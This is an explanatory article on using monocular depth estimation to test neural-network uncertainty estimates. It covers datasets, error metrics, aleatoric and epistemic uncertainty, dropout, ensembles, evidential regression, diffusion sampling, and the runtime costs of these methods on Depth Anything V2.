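# Monocular depth estimation as a test of uncertainty estimates, on familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial images

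## Depth from one image, and why it is used to test uncertainty

Monocular depth estimation is the task of predicting the distance to each visible point in a scene, using a single ordinary colour image. The output is a depth map, an array with one distance for each pixel. Robots and driver-assistance systems use these maps to find obstacles, and phone cameras use them to blur the background of portraits. A single camera is cheaper than the stereo pairs and laser scanners that measure distance directly.

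Machine-learning researchers also use the task to test uncertainty estimates. A neural network that predicts the distance at each pixel can also output an estimate of how far off each prediction may be, and these estimates form an uncertainty map. Instruments can measure the true distances, so researchers can check whether the pixels with high uncertainty also have large errors. This check matters most on images unlike the network's training data, where errors tend to be larger.

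A metric depth network predicts distances in metres. A relative depth network predicts them only up to an unknown scale, and sometimes an unknown offset as well. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, that if a relative depth map D is a valid answer, then so is αD + β for any scale α and shift β.

### What a single image leaves open

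A camera with focal length f projects an object of height H at distance Z to a height of h = fH/Z in the image. If H and Z shrink by the same factor, h stays the same. A car 1.5 metres tall and 15 metres away therefore fills the same pixels as a 15-centimetre model of it 1.5 metres away. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) were the first to train a deep convolutional network for the task, in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*. They point out that whole scenes can be ambiguous in the same way, as with a normal room and a dollhouse, and that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Prediction works because most of those scenes are physically implausible, but real rooms and furniture vary in size, so some ambiguity remains.

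Eigen and colleagues also measured how much this ambiguity adds to the error. They shifted their network's predictions for each indoor image so that the average log depth matched the true value. This reduced the error in log depth from 0.28 to 0.22. The same correction reduced the error of Make3D, an older system, from 0.41 to 0.33. About a fifth of each system's error therefore came from getting the overall scale of the scene wrong.

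To choose among the possible scenes, a network has to rely on regularities in its training images. In human vision, psychologists call such hints pictorial cues. They include the apparent size of familiar objects, their position in the image, the convergence of parallel lines, and occlusion, where a near object hides part of a far one. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of these cues MonoDepth, a widely used network for driving scenes, depends on. They cut cars out of street images and pasted them into others at simulated distances of one to three times the original. When both the size of the car and its vertical position changed with distance, as they would in reality, the estimates were about right. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed the distance, but were slightly too large and more scattered. When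 only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change.

MonoDepth's estimates therefore depended mainly on where an object touches the ground. For a camera with focal length f at height Y above a flat road, a contact point that lies y below the horizon in the image is at distance Z = fY/y. This rule works for any object on the ground, but only if the road is flat and the camera angle is known. When the camera pitched up or down, the depth map reflected only 60% of the change in unmodified images, and 71% in images that van Dijk and de Croon cropped to imitate a larger pitch. They also pasted in a refrigerator and a dog, which were absent from the training images, and the depth map showed flat road in place of both.

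This result covers one network and one kind of scene, and the analysis is hard to repeat more widely with ordinary photographs because the cues occur together. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) reports that in DepthCues, an earlier test set made mostly of real photographs, 60–80% of the images contain occlusion, height in the image, relative size and linear perspective, while five other cues appear in fewer than 10%. Still, the refrigerator example shows why a depth map alone is not enough, since a smooth stretch of predicted road gives no sign that the prediction is wrong. An uncertainty map could show the error if the uncertainty rose at those pixels.

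### The datasets and their sensors

Three datasets recur in this research. NYU Depth v2 contains video of 464 indoor scenes in three cities, with 1,449 densely labelled pairs of colour and depth images and another 407,024 unlabelled frames (Silberman, Kohli and colleagues, *NYU Depth Dataset V2*). The depths come from a Microsoft Kinect, a games accessory that projects a fixed pattern of infrared speckles into the room and records it with an infrared camera beside the projector. Each speckle shifts sideways in the camera's image by an amount that depends on the distance of the surface it lands on, and the device triangulates depth from that shift.

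*Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications* (Khoshelham and Oude Elberink, 2012) found that the random error in Kinect depth measurements grows with the square of the distance, from a few millimetres to about 4 centimetres at the maximum range of 5 metres. That is small compared with the error of a depth network, which may well be off by 40 centimetres at 4 metres. Missing values are a bigger problem. They occur where shiny surfaces overexpose the infrared image, where strong light washes out the speckles, and where a surface is hidden from either the projector or the camera.

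Eigen and colleagues left these missing pixels out of training but tested on a version of the data with the gaps filled in. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) filled the gaps with an interpolation algorithm before training. The filled-in depths are estimates rather than measurements, and they occur at windows, mirrors and object edges, where a good network should report high uncertainty. The score is therefore least trustworthy at the pixels of most interest for testing uncertainty.

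KITTI consists of street scenes filmed from a moving car. A rotating lidar on the roof measured the depths with laser pulses. Its measurements reach much further than the Kinect's but are sparse, covering about 5% of the pixels, or some 23,000 points in an image of 1242 by 375, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. The points lie only in the lower part of the image. The scanner records them at slightly different moments while the car moves, so two readings for one pixel can conflict. Distant and moving objects have the noisiest values.

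ApolloScape is another collection of outdoor driving images. Uncertainty researchers use it mainly as unfamiliar input for networks trained only on indoor images. Amini and colleagues used it this way and did not need the true distances, because they compared the average uncertainty for each image with the average on indoor images. This comparison can show whether uncertainty rises on street images, but not whether it rises by the right amount.

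### Measures of depth error

Three measures appear in nearly every paper. Write d for the predicted depth of a pixel and d* for the measured one.

- Absolute relative error (AbsRel) is the average of |d − d*| / d* over all pixels that have a measurement.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (d − d*)², in metres.
- The threshold accuracy δ₁ is the share of pixels whose prediction lies within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, that is, where the larger of d/d* and d*/d is below 1.25.

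Suppose a network estimates that a car 20 metres away is at 22 metres and a wall 2 metres away is at 2.6 metres. The relative errors are 10% and 30%, so AbsRel is 0.2. Only the car is within the factor of 1.25, so δ₁ is 50%. RMSE is about 1.5 metres, and nearly all of it comes from the car, so it would be the wrong metric for a robot about to drive into the wall. The choice of metric also affects how an uncertainty map is judged, because a map that ranks pixels well by error in metres may rank them poorly by relative error.

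### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, made depth a standard example in this field. They separate two sources of error. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Their example is a photograph of a featureless wall, which gives almost no information about distance however many walls the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. In their indoor experiments, it was high on people, who are rare in the training images. Their conference poster adds that a more precise sensor would reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so it is irreducible only for a given camera.

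The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when the test images differ from the training data. In-distribution images come from the same source as the training data, such as new rooms for a network trained on rooms. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source, such as streets for that same network. Adversarial images are images that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the network err. A street photograph can be sharp, well lit and full of perspective lines, so its aleatoric uncertainty may be low. Only its epistemic uncertainty should rise, because the network has never learned from anything like it.

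Kendall and Gal tested this prediction with Make3D, a set of 534 outdoor images with laser-measured depths that shares its name with the older system. They trained one network on all the training images, one on half and one on a quarter. For aleatoric uncertainty, each network output a variance alongside each depth. For epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the predicted depths varied. They then tested two of the networks on indoor images from NYU Depth v2. The table gives averages over all pixels.

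| Training images | Test images | RMSE | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYU Depth v2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYU Depth v2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data cut the epistemic variance by almost two thirds and left the aleatoric variance about the same. On the unfamiliar rooms, the epistemic variance rose by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The aleatoric variance fell slightly, so a network with only that output would have shown slightly less uncertainty on the rooms than on scenes like those it was trained on.

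The evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. Kendall and Gal report no depth error for the indoor images, so the table cannot show whether the uncertainty grew with the error. It gives only averages over whole test sets, which don't show how often a single indoor image would stand out from the outdoor ones. The network with all the training data also had a lower epistemic variance on unfamiliar rooms (4.87) than the network with a quarter of the data had on familiar scenes (7.73), so a threshold for flagging unfamiliar images that was tuned on one network would fail on the other.

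Kendall and Gal also discarded the most uncertain pixels and measured accuracy on the rest. The aleatoric and epistemic versions of the network gave very similar curves. They conclude that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, that kind partly compensates for the absence of the other. High "aleatoric" uncertainty at a pixel may therefore include some of the model's ignorance.

Amini and colleagues adopted the task in a 2020 NeurIPS paper. They trained on more than 27,000 indoor image pairs from NYU Depth v2, then used street scenes from ApolloScape as the unfamiliar images and adversarial images as an extreme case. Their method, evidential regression, estimates both kinds of uncertainty from a single run of the network. They compared it with repeated runs under dropout (the random switching-off that Kendall and Gal used) and with ensembles of separately trained networks. Training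 on indoor scenes and testing on unfamiliar streets became a common template.

### The case for depth as a test

Much of the earlier work on uncertainty used small problems. Amini and colleagues began with a one-dimensional curve and nine small datasets on subjects such as house prices and wine quality, where the network predicts one number per example. They chose depth to test whether their method still worked on a large problem. Their depth network predicts 20,480 values for each image, one for every pixel of the downsized image.

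The output is also continuous, and a plain depth network gives only a value, such as 4.2 metres, with no measure of its uncertainty. A classification network outputs a score for every class, and users can read a low top score as doubt, though Kendall and Gal warn that such scores do not necessarily capture the model's uncertainty. Because depth errors vary in size, researchers can check whether a stated uncertainty of 30 centimetres goes with errors of about 30 centimetres, which is a finer test than checking whether a label was right or wrong.

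Depth datasets also provide many measured values to check predictions against. A Kinect frame holds about 300,000 points and a lidar scan holds thousands, whereas the labels in many other vision tasks depend on human judgement. Researchers do not have to add artificial noise to produce uncertain pixels, because every dataset already contains mirrors, blank walls and distant objects.

Depth estimation is also used to test uncertainty because mistakes can have serious consequences. Kendall and Gal open their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of a driver-assistance product mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that prediction. This motive explains why so many of the test images show roads, but the crash is not evidence that any particular method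 would have helped.

### Weaknesses of the test

Depth errors within an image are correlated, so its 300,000 pixels amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent trials. If a network misjudges the size of a room, every depth in the image is wrong in the same direction, as the scale experiment of Eigen and colleagues shows. A test on 700 images is therefore closer to a test with 700 cases than to one with 200 million, and error bars that treat pixels as independent will be much too narrow. An ordinary uncertainty map gives one number per pixel, so it cannot show that all the pixels are likely to be wrong together.

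Unknown scale also complicates scoring. A relative depth network's error in metres is undefined until someone rescales its output, usually with the scale and shift that best match the true depths. In their survey, Liu and colleagues apply this fit even to metric networks in order to compare all models on equal terms. This is reasonable for comparing shapes. In a test of uncertainty, however, the fit removes the scale error before scoring, so a network that correctly gave high uncertainty about the scale gets no credit for it.

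KITTI's lidar gives no depth for the upper part of the image, and the Kinect gives none for many windows and mirrors. A test that skips pixels without measured depth therefore doesn't evaluate the uncertainty estimates in those areas.

Epistemic uncertainty is the hardest part to test because no instrument measures it. A sensor gives the true depth, which is enough to compute the error, but a single error does not show whether the image was ambiguous or the model's training had a gap. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which also uses monocular depth as its worked example, notes that the computed aleatoric and epistemic values only approximate the true ones. Researchers therefore test epistemic uncertainty indirectly. They vary the amount of training data, as Kendall and Gal did, or show the network images that they have good reason to call unfamiliar and check whether its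 estimated epistemic uncertainty rises. The test with unfamiliar images depends on how well researchers have judged which images are unfamiliar to the network.

### Depth foundation models and what still counts as unfamiliar

In 2017 it was easy to judge whether an image was out-of-distribution. A network typically learned from one kind of scene, whether from the 400 training images of Make3D or from the 120,000 indoor images that Eigen and colleagues used, and any other kind of scene was out-of-distribution. Depth foundation models have made this harder to judge, because they learn from very large and varied image collections and are meant to work on any scene. Depth Anything, a prominent example described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, used 1.5 million images with depth labels and 62 million without. An already trained model supplied the depths for the unlabelled images. The successor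 to Depth Anything, V2, replaced the real labelled images with synthetic ones, whose depths are exact even at windows and thin edges.

Accuracy on NYU Depth v2 has risen steeply. The original network of Eigen and colleagues placed 61.1% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, Kendall and Gal's best model reached 81.7%, and several models in the 2026 survey exceed 98%. The survey's figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because it first fits scale and shift to the true depths, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Results on other datasets are less consistent. The best model in the survey reached 77.9% on Sintel, a set of frames from an animated film.

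Metric depth is even harder to estimate. *FoundationGeo* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same group, reports that its model, without training on the target datasets, predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 80.8% of pixels, averaged over seven benchmarks.

Depth models have become more accurate, but the survey still lists uncertainty estimation as an open problem. It describes ensembles and repeated runs under dropout as impractical for models of this size. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) warn that strong benchmark results can tempt people to deploy these models naively. They note that little earlier work had combined uncertainty estimation with foundation models, and they add five uncertainty methods to Depth Anything V2.

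The contrast between rooms and streets no longer separates familiar from unfamiliar images for a foundation model trained on 63 million images, because its training data contain many of both. Low uncertainty on a street image may therefore be correct. If the model is then fine-tuned on the indoor images of NYU Depth v2 to predict depths in metres, streets are unfamiliar relative to the last stage of training but familiar relative to the first, and there is no convention for which stage should count. It is also hard to confirm that the 63 million images include nothing resembling the chosen test set.

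Some scenes remain outside the usual range, and the survey names medical, satellite and underwater images. It also describes persistent failures on sky, object boundaries and transparent or reflective surfaces in ordinary pictures. The camera can also make an image unfamiliar. FoundationGeo trained on 10.2 million images and found that metric accuracy was good on benchmarks whose focal lengths were common in the training data, including NYU Depth v2 and KITTI, and worse on four benchmarks whose focal lengths were rare. Those benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that focal length was the cause. But training on extra synthetic images rendered at varied focal lengths improved robustness, which supports that explanation. A picture of an ordinary street can therefore be out-of-distribution if its focal length was rare in the training data, even for a model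 trained on millions of street images.

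## How a depth network produces an uncertainty for each pixel

Most methods produce an uncertainty map in one of two ways. Researchers either train the depth network to output an uncertainty alongside the depth, or obtain several depth maps of the same image and measure how much they differ at each pixel. The choice affects which kind of uncertainty the map can contain and how long each image takes to process.

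### A variance predicted with the depth

The simplest change is a second output channel. Kendall and Gal treat the measured depth d* at a pixel as a draw from a Gaussian distribution. The predicted depth d is its mean, and the network also predicts its variance σ². Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the measured depths, which for one pixel is, up to a constant,

L = (d* − d)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

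The loss trains the network to predict σ² without needing a correct value for it, which no sensor supplies. The first term penalises errors, but less where the variance is large. The second term grows with the variance, so the network cannot lower its loss by giving every pixel a huge uncertainty. Setting the derivative of L with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = (d* − d)², so the best variance for a pixel is its squared error. That error is not available when the network makes its prediction, but the network can learn the average squared error on training pixels that look similar.

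If the predicted depth at a pixel is wrong by 0.4 metres, the loss is 5.7 with σ = 0.1 metres, −0.4 with σ = 0.4 metres and 0.7 with σ = 2 metres. An uncertainty four times too small therefore raises the loss far more than one five times too large, so training quickly increases σ wherever errors are large.

In practice the network predicts log σ², which avoids division by zero. The factor 1/σ² also reduces the influence of noisy pixels on the depth prediction, and Kendall and Gal attribute part of their gain in accuracy to this effect. In their experiments they replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which changes the loss to |d* − d|/σ + log σ. In that version σ is a scale parameter and the variance is 2σ². Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt (2023) apply this conversion in *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net* before they compare methods.

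The predicted variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. The network learns it entirely from its errors on training images, and no term in the loss concerns other kinds of image. This fits Kendall and Gal's experiment with Make3D, where the predicted variance fell slightly on unfamiliar rooms. The extra channel for the variance adds almost nothing to the running time.

Hu, Peng and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty Quantification in Depth Estimation via Constrained Ordinal Regression* that the Gaussian loss often makes training slow and unstable, because the variance can become very small for some inputs. They instead divide the depth range into bins that widen with distance and train the network to output a probability for each bin. The mean of this distribution is the predicted depth, and its variance is the aleatoric uncertainty.

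Unlike a Gaussian, a distribution over bins can also have two peaks. Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a chair 2 metres from the camera, with a wall behind it 6 metres from the camera, and half of the similar training pixels belonged to the near surface and half to the far one. The Gaussian loss is then lowest at a depth of 4 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The uncertainty is reasonable, but the predicted point lies in the empty space between the chair and the wall. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (2026) attributes these "flying points" to giving each pixel a single depth, and replaces that output with a mixture of several distributions. A glass cup causes the same problem because a single line of sight meets both sides of the cup and the wall behind it, and all of these depths are valid.

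### When there are no measured depths to train on

Many depth networks for driving are self-supervised, meaning they train without depth measurements. The network predicts depth for one image, and the training software uses that depth to reconstruct the image from a second view of the same scene. The loss is the mismatch between the reconstructed image and the real one. The second view comes from either a stereo camera or another frame of the same video. With video, a network must also estimate how the camera moved between frames.

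*On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of adding uncertainty to self-supervised depth networks. One option replaces the depth error in the likelihood loss with the image mismatch. The resulting uncertainty describes differences in image appearance rather than errors in metres. When the network is trained on video, this uncertainty also mixes errors in depth with errors in the estimated camera motion.

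Their own method, self-teaching, avoids this mixture. They train one network in the usual self-supervised way, then use the Laplace loss to train a second copy to reproduce the first one's depth maps. The second copy outputs both depth and uncertainty in a single run, but the method requires training two networks. With video training, the second copy was also slightly more accurate than the first, with an AbsRel of 0.087 compared with 0.090. But its uncertainty reflects how hard the first network's output is to reproduce. If the first network makes the same mistake on every shop window, the second can learn that mistake and assign it a low uncertainty.

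### Learned confidence weights

A related method has the network output a confidence C for each pixel and multiplies the pixel's depth loss ℓ by it. Landgraf and colleagues adapted it to Depth Anything V2 with the loss

L = C · ℓ − α log C

where α is 0.2. The logarithm stops the network from setting every confidence to zero. For a given ℓ the loss is lowest at C = α/ℓ, so a pixel with a typical loss of 0.01 ends up with a confidence of 20 and one with a typical loss of 0.1 with a confidence of 2.

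With C = 1/σ², this loss has the same form as the Gaussian loss, apart from the weight on the logarithm and the choice of ℓ. Landgraf and colleagues use a loss on log depth that reduces the penalty for errors in overall scale, so the confidence has no unit of length. It can rank pixels, but it would have to be converted to give an error in metres. Like the predicted variance, it is learned from training errors, mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, and needs only one extra channel.

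### Dropout at test time

Measuring epistemic uncertainty exactly would require computing how much the predictions differ across every setting of the network's weights that is compatible with the training data. This is intractable for a deep network, but Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with little computation.

Researchers originally used dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random parts at test time and runs the same image T times, so each run uses a slightly different network. The mean of the T depths is the prediction and their variance is the epistemic uncertainty:

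epistemic variance = (1/T) Σ dₜ² − ((1/T) Σ dₜ)²

If the network also predicts a variance σₜ² in each run, the average of those variances is the aleatoric part, and the total variance is that average plus the variance of the predicted depths across runs. Suppose five runs predict depths of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5 metres for a pixel. The mean is 4.1 metres and the variance is 0.044, so the standard deviation is 0.21 metres. If each run also predicts a variance of 0.09, the total variance is 0.134 and the total uncertainty, its square root, is 0.37 metres.

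Researchers dispute how well this approximates the ideal calculation. Kendall and Gal present it as approximate Bayesian inference, but Hu and colleagues cite an objection that dropout changes the underlying model and so doesn't qualify. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the researcher chooses. Kendall and Gal switched off 20% of units, while Landgraf and colleagues used 10%.

The main drawback is speed, since T samples usually take about T times as long as one. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image, so their 50 samples would take about 7.5 seconds. A network with dropout only in its last few layers is faster to sample, because the earlier layers need to run only once.

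Dropout can also make the depth estimates less accurate. Poggi and colleagues added it to the decoder of Monodepth2, a widely used self-supervised network, and averaged eight runs. The mean absolute relative error (AbsRel) rose from 0.090 to 0.101 after training on video, and roughly doubled, from 0.084 to 0.172, after training on video and stereo pairs together.

### Ensembles and sub-ensembles

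A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. At test time, every network predicts depths for the image. The mean and variance of these depths are used as with dropout, and *On the Uncertain Single-View Depths in Colonoscopies* (2021) adds the networks' predicted variances in the same way to get a total.

The networks' predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer, but nothing in the training forces them to agree on unfamiliar images. Baumann and colleagues add that separately trained networks can settle on quite different solutions, whereas dropout samples stay close to a single one. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because all the networks learned from the same images. If each network locates objects by where they touch the road, as MonoDepth did, they may all miss the same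 object.

An ensemble of N networks needs N training runs, N sets of weights and N forward passes per image. Several variants reduce one or more of these requirements.

- In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network trains on a random part of the data. Poggi and colleagues used eight networks with 25% of the images each. Hu and colleagues, who reweight the training data instead, save time by starting each copy from the weights of a fully trained network.
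- A snapshot ensemble comes from a single training. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, and the researcher saves the weights at the end of each cycle. Poggi and colleagues ran 20 cycles and used eight of the saved networks. This saves training time but not memory or running time.
- A sub-ensemble repeats only the last part of the network. Landgraf and colleagues attached ten depth heads with different random starting weights to one encoder, the part that turns the image into features. Each training batch updates only one head, in rotation. The encoder runs once per image, and the heads' ten depth maps supply the mean and variance.
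- Baumann and colleagues trained two subnetworks inside one network. Each has its own small encoder and decoder, but they share the large middle part. In training the two receive different images, so that they learn to work independently. At test time both receive the same image, and a single run gives two predictions.

These savings also limit how the members' predictions can differ. The heads of a sub-ensemble all receive the same features, so if the encoder misses something, the differences between their predictions cannot show it. Baumann and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their two subnetworks the same training image more often. Depth accuracy improved, but the predictions became more alike and the network underestimated its epistemic uncertainty.

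### Evidential regression

Dropout and ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty by making repeated predictions. Evidential regression, a method from Amini and colleagues, needs only one run because it changes what the network outputs. For each pixel, the network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances, rather than the single mean and variance that a Gaussian head outputs. The wider this distribution is, the less well determined the mean and variance are.

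As before, the measured depth d* comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², but now both are unknown. Given σ², the mean μ follows a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown variances, with parameters α and β. The joint distribution is called the Normal Inverse-Gamma:

p(μ, σ²) = [β^α √ν / (Γ(α) √(2πσ²))] · (1/σ²)^(α+1) · exp(−[2β + ν(γ − μ)²] / (2σ²))

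Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The network has four output maps, one each for γ, ν, α and β. The function log(1 + eˣ) keeps the last three positive, and the network adds 1 to α because the average of σ² exists only when α is above 1. Three quantities follow directly from the outputs:

- the predicted depth is γ
- the aleatoric variance is the expected value of σ², which is β/(α − 1)
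- the epistemic variance is the variance of μ, which is β/(ν(α − 1))

Suppose that for one pixel the network outputs γ = 2.0 metres, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 0.08. The aleatoric variance is 0.08/2 = 0.04, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The epistemic variance is 0.04/4 = 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The parameter ν works like a count of imaginary earlier measurements of this depth. Four measurements with a noise of 0.2 metres would fix their average to within 0.2/√4 = 0.1 metres, the same as the epistemic uncertainty here. With ν = 100, the epistemic uncertainty would shrink to 2 centimetres, while the aleatoric uncertainty would stay at 0.2 metres.

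Training data contain d* but not μ or σ². Averaging over all the Gaussians that the four outputs allow gives a Student-t distribution for d*, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. It is centred on γ, with squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. For the example pixel, the scale is 0.18 metres and there are six degrees of freedom, so the total variance is 0.05 square metres, the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

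The first part of the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L₁ = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(d* − γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)), with Ω = 2β(1 + ν)

For the example pixel, L₁ is −0.74 if the true depth is 2.0 metres and 2.10 if it is 2.5 metres. As with the Gaussian loss, the network can reduce L₁ at pixels like this one by widening the distribution.

Amini and colleagues found that this part alone produces overconfident estimates, so they add a penalty on evidence where the prediction is wrong:

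L₂ = |d* − γ| · (2ν + α)

They call 2ν + α the total evidence. It is 11 for the example pixel, so an error of 0.5 metres gives a penalty of 5.5. If the network had output ν = 1, the evidence would have been 5 and the penalty 2.5, and the epistemic uncertainty would have been 0.2 metres instead of 0.1. The penalty therefore trains the network to lower ν where it tends to be wrong. A pixel with no error gets no penalty, however high its evidence.

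The full loss is L₁ + λL₂. The researcher has to choose λ, and too large a value inflates the uncertainty everywhere. Amini and colleagues list the need to tune λ among the method's main limitations.

The method needs one training run and one forward pass per image. Because it trains without out-of-distribution images, nothing in the loss directly requires low evidence on an unfamiliar street, and whether ν falls there depends on how the network generalises. The division into two kinds of uncertainty is also less exact than the formulas suggest, because the likelihood does not determine all four outputs, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) showed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*.

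### Methods for a finished network

All the methods so far affect training. In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) note that retraining may be impossible because an engineer has already adapted the network to particular hardware, or because an outside supplier provided it without the training data.

The easiest way to get uncertainties from a trained network is to run it on the image and on a mirrored copy. Mirroring moves the depths to mirrored positions without changing them, so a consistent network should give the same map for both after the second output is flipped back. Poggi and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two depths at each pixel as the uncertainty, which requires running the network twice. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025) applied this test to the depth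 network Depth Pro and found the largest differences at object boundaries and in complex shapes such as foliage.

Flip disagreement measures how sensitive the network is to mirroring the image, which doesn't correspond neatly to either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. It misses any error the network makes on both the image and its mirror image. A network that mistakes a dollhouse for a full-sized room will probably do the same with the mirror image, so the two depth maps will agree.

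Landgraf and colleagues also flip the image vertically and take the variance of all three depth maps. The vertical flip is a questionable test because networks can rely heavily on vertical position, and the fine-tuning included only horizontal flips. Averaging the three maps raised RMSE on NYU Depth v2 from 0.340 to 0.399 metres with the smallest encoder, which suggests that at least one of the flipped predictions was poor.

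Hornauer and colleagues take the flip test further with a gradient-based score. It works as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and on its mirror image, and flip the second depth map back.
2. Compute the squared difference between the two maps at each pixel. This acts as a loss, although no training takes place.
3. Propagate the loss backwards through the decoder. Training would compute how the loss changes with the weights. Here the software computes how it changes with the features inside a decoder layer, which still have a position in the image.
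4. At each position take the largest value across the layer's channels, enlarge the result to the size of the image, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The score can come from a single layer or from the maximum over several, which avoids having to pick the best layer. On KITTI, with a Monodepth2 trained on video, the score ranked pixels by error much better than the flip difference alone, but on NYU Depth v2 the improvement was small. The last step rescales the scores so that the most uncertain pixel in every image gets a 1. The scores can therefore show which part of an image is doubtful but are poorly suited to showing that one image is more doubtful than another, which is a drawback for unfamiliar images.

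Another option is to train a second network to predict the depth network's errors, which leaves the depth predictions unchanged. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) did this for a network trained on NYU Depth v2, using about 3,000 images, or 10% of the original training data. The method requires images with measured depths, and the type of image augmentation used to train the second network made a large difference to its quality.

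With video, a robot can compare the network's predictions for the same surface from successive viewpoints. *UfM* (2026) does this with an already trained Depth Anything V2, running the network once per image. It gave well-calibrated uncertainty on many of 100 indoor sequences but poor results on others.

### Samples from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ke, Obukhov and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce depth maps this way, with the photograph as an extra input. The resulting model, Marigold, starts from different noise on each run, so two runs on the same photograph produce different depth maps.

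Ke and colleagues use these differences to improve accuracy. They run the model N times, find the scale and shift for each map that bring all the maps closest together, and take the median at each pixel. The spread of the aligned maps can serve as an uncertainty map without further training. *DepthFM* (2024), which uses a faster method related to diffusion, takes the standard deviation across samples, which is high along edges, and describes it as an "uncalibrated uncertainty". *Fractal Autoregressive Depth Estimation with Continuous Token Diffusion* (2026) computes the merged depth map and an uncertainty map in one optimisation, and calls the uncertainty a proxy.

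The spread of the samples is easiest to interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The model learns to generate the range of depth maps that could plausibly go with a photograph, and its weights are the same in every run, so the samples do not show what a differently trained model would have predicted. The spread may still be a useful warning of errors in general. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) found that it correlated with prediction error in regression problems.

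Aligning the maps also removes disagreement about scale. If half the samples show a small room and half a large one, the aligned maps may be nearly identical and the uncertainty close to zero. That is acceptable for relative depth, but a robot that needs distances in metres would also need a separate estimate of the uncertainty about scale.

Each sample takes several denoising steps, and drawing N samples multiplies that computation by N. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) changes the final layer of a Marigold-style network so that it predicts a distribution, and evaluates both the depth and the distribution on five real datasets.

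### What the methods cost on Depth Anything V2

Landgraf and colleagues measured five of these methods on the same foundation model, Depth Anything V2, and the same type of graphics processor, an Nvidia A100. The table gives their results for indoor images from NYU Depth v2. The model comes with encoders of different sizes, and the parameter counts are for the smallest.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Time per image, smallest encoder | Time per image, largest encoder |
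|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 24.8 | 12.9 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Gaussian head | 24.8 | 12.9 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Learned confidence | 24.8 | 12.9 ms | 57.0 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | 49.3 | 36.5 ms | 131.6 ms |
| Two flips and the original | 24.8 | 40.0 ms | 172.6 ms |
| Dropout, ten samples | 24.8 | 128.4 ms | 569.8 ms |

The methods take similar times to train. One pass through the training images took 27 seconds without uncertainty and 30 seconds with dropout, the slowest method. The differences are large at test time. With the largest encoder, ten dropout samples take 570 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 8 metres. As the encoder grows, sub-ensembles go from 2.8 times the basic running time to 2.3 times, because the encoder still runs only once.

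This comparison omits evidential regression and full ensembles. Baumann and colleagues timed both on a much smaller network with 7.4 million parameters. Evidential regression took 4 milliseconds per image. An ensemble of five networks took 14 milliseconds and needed 37.2 million parameters. Dropout took 14 milliseconds with five samples and 27 with ten.

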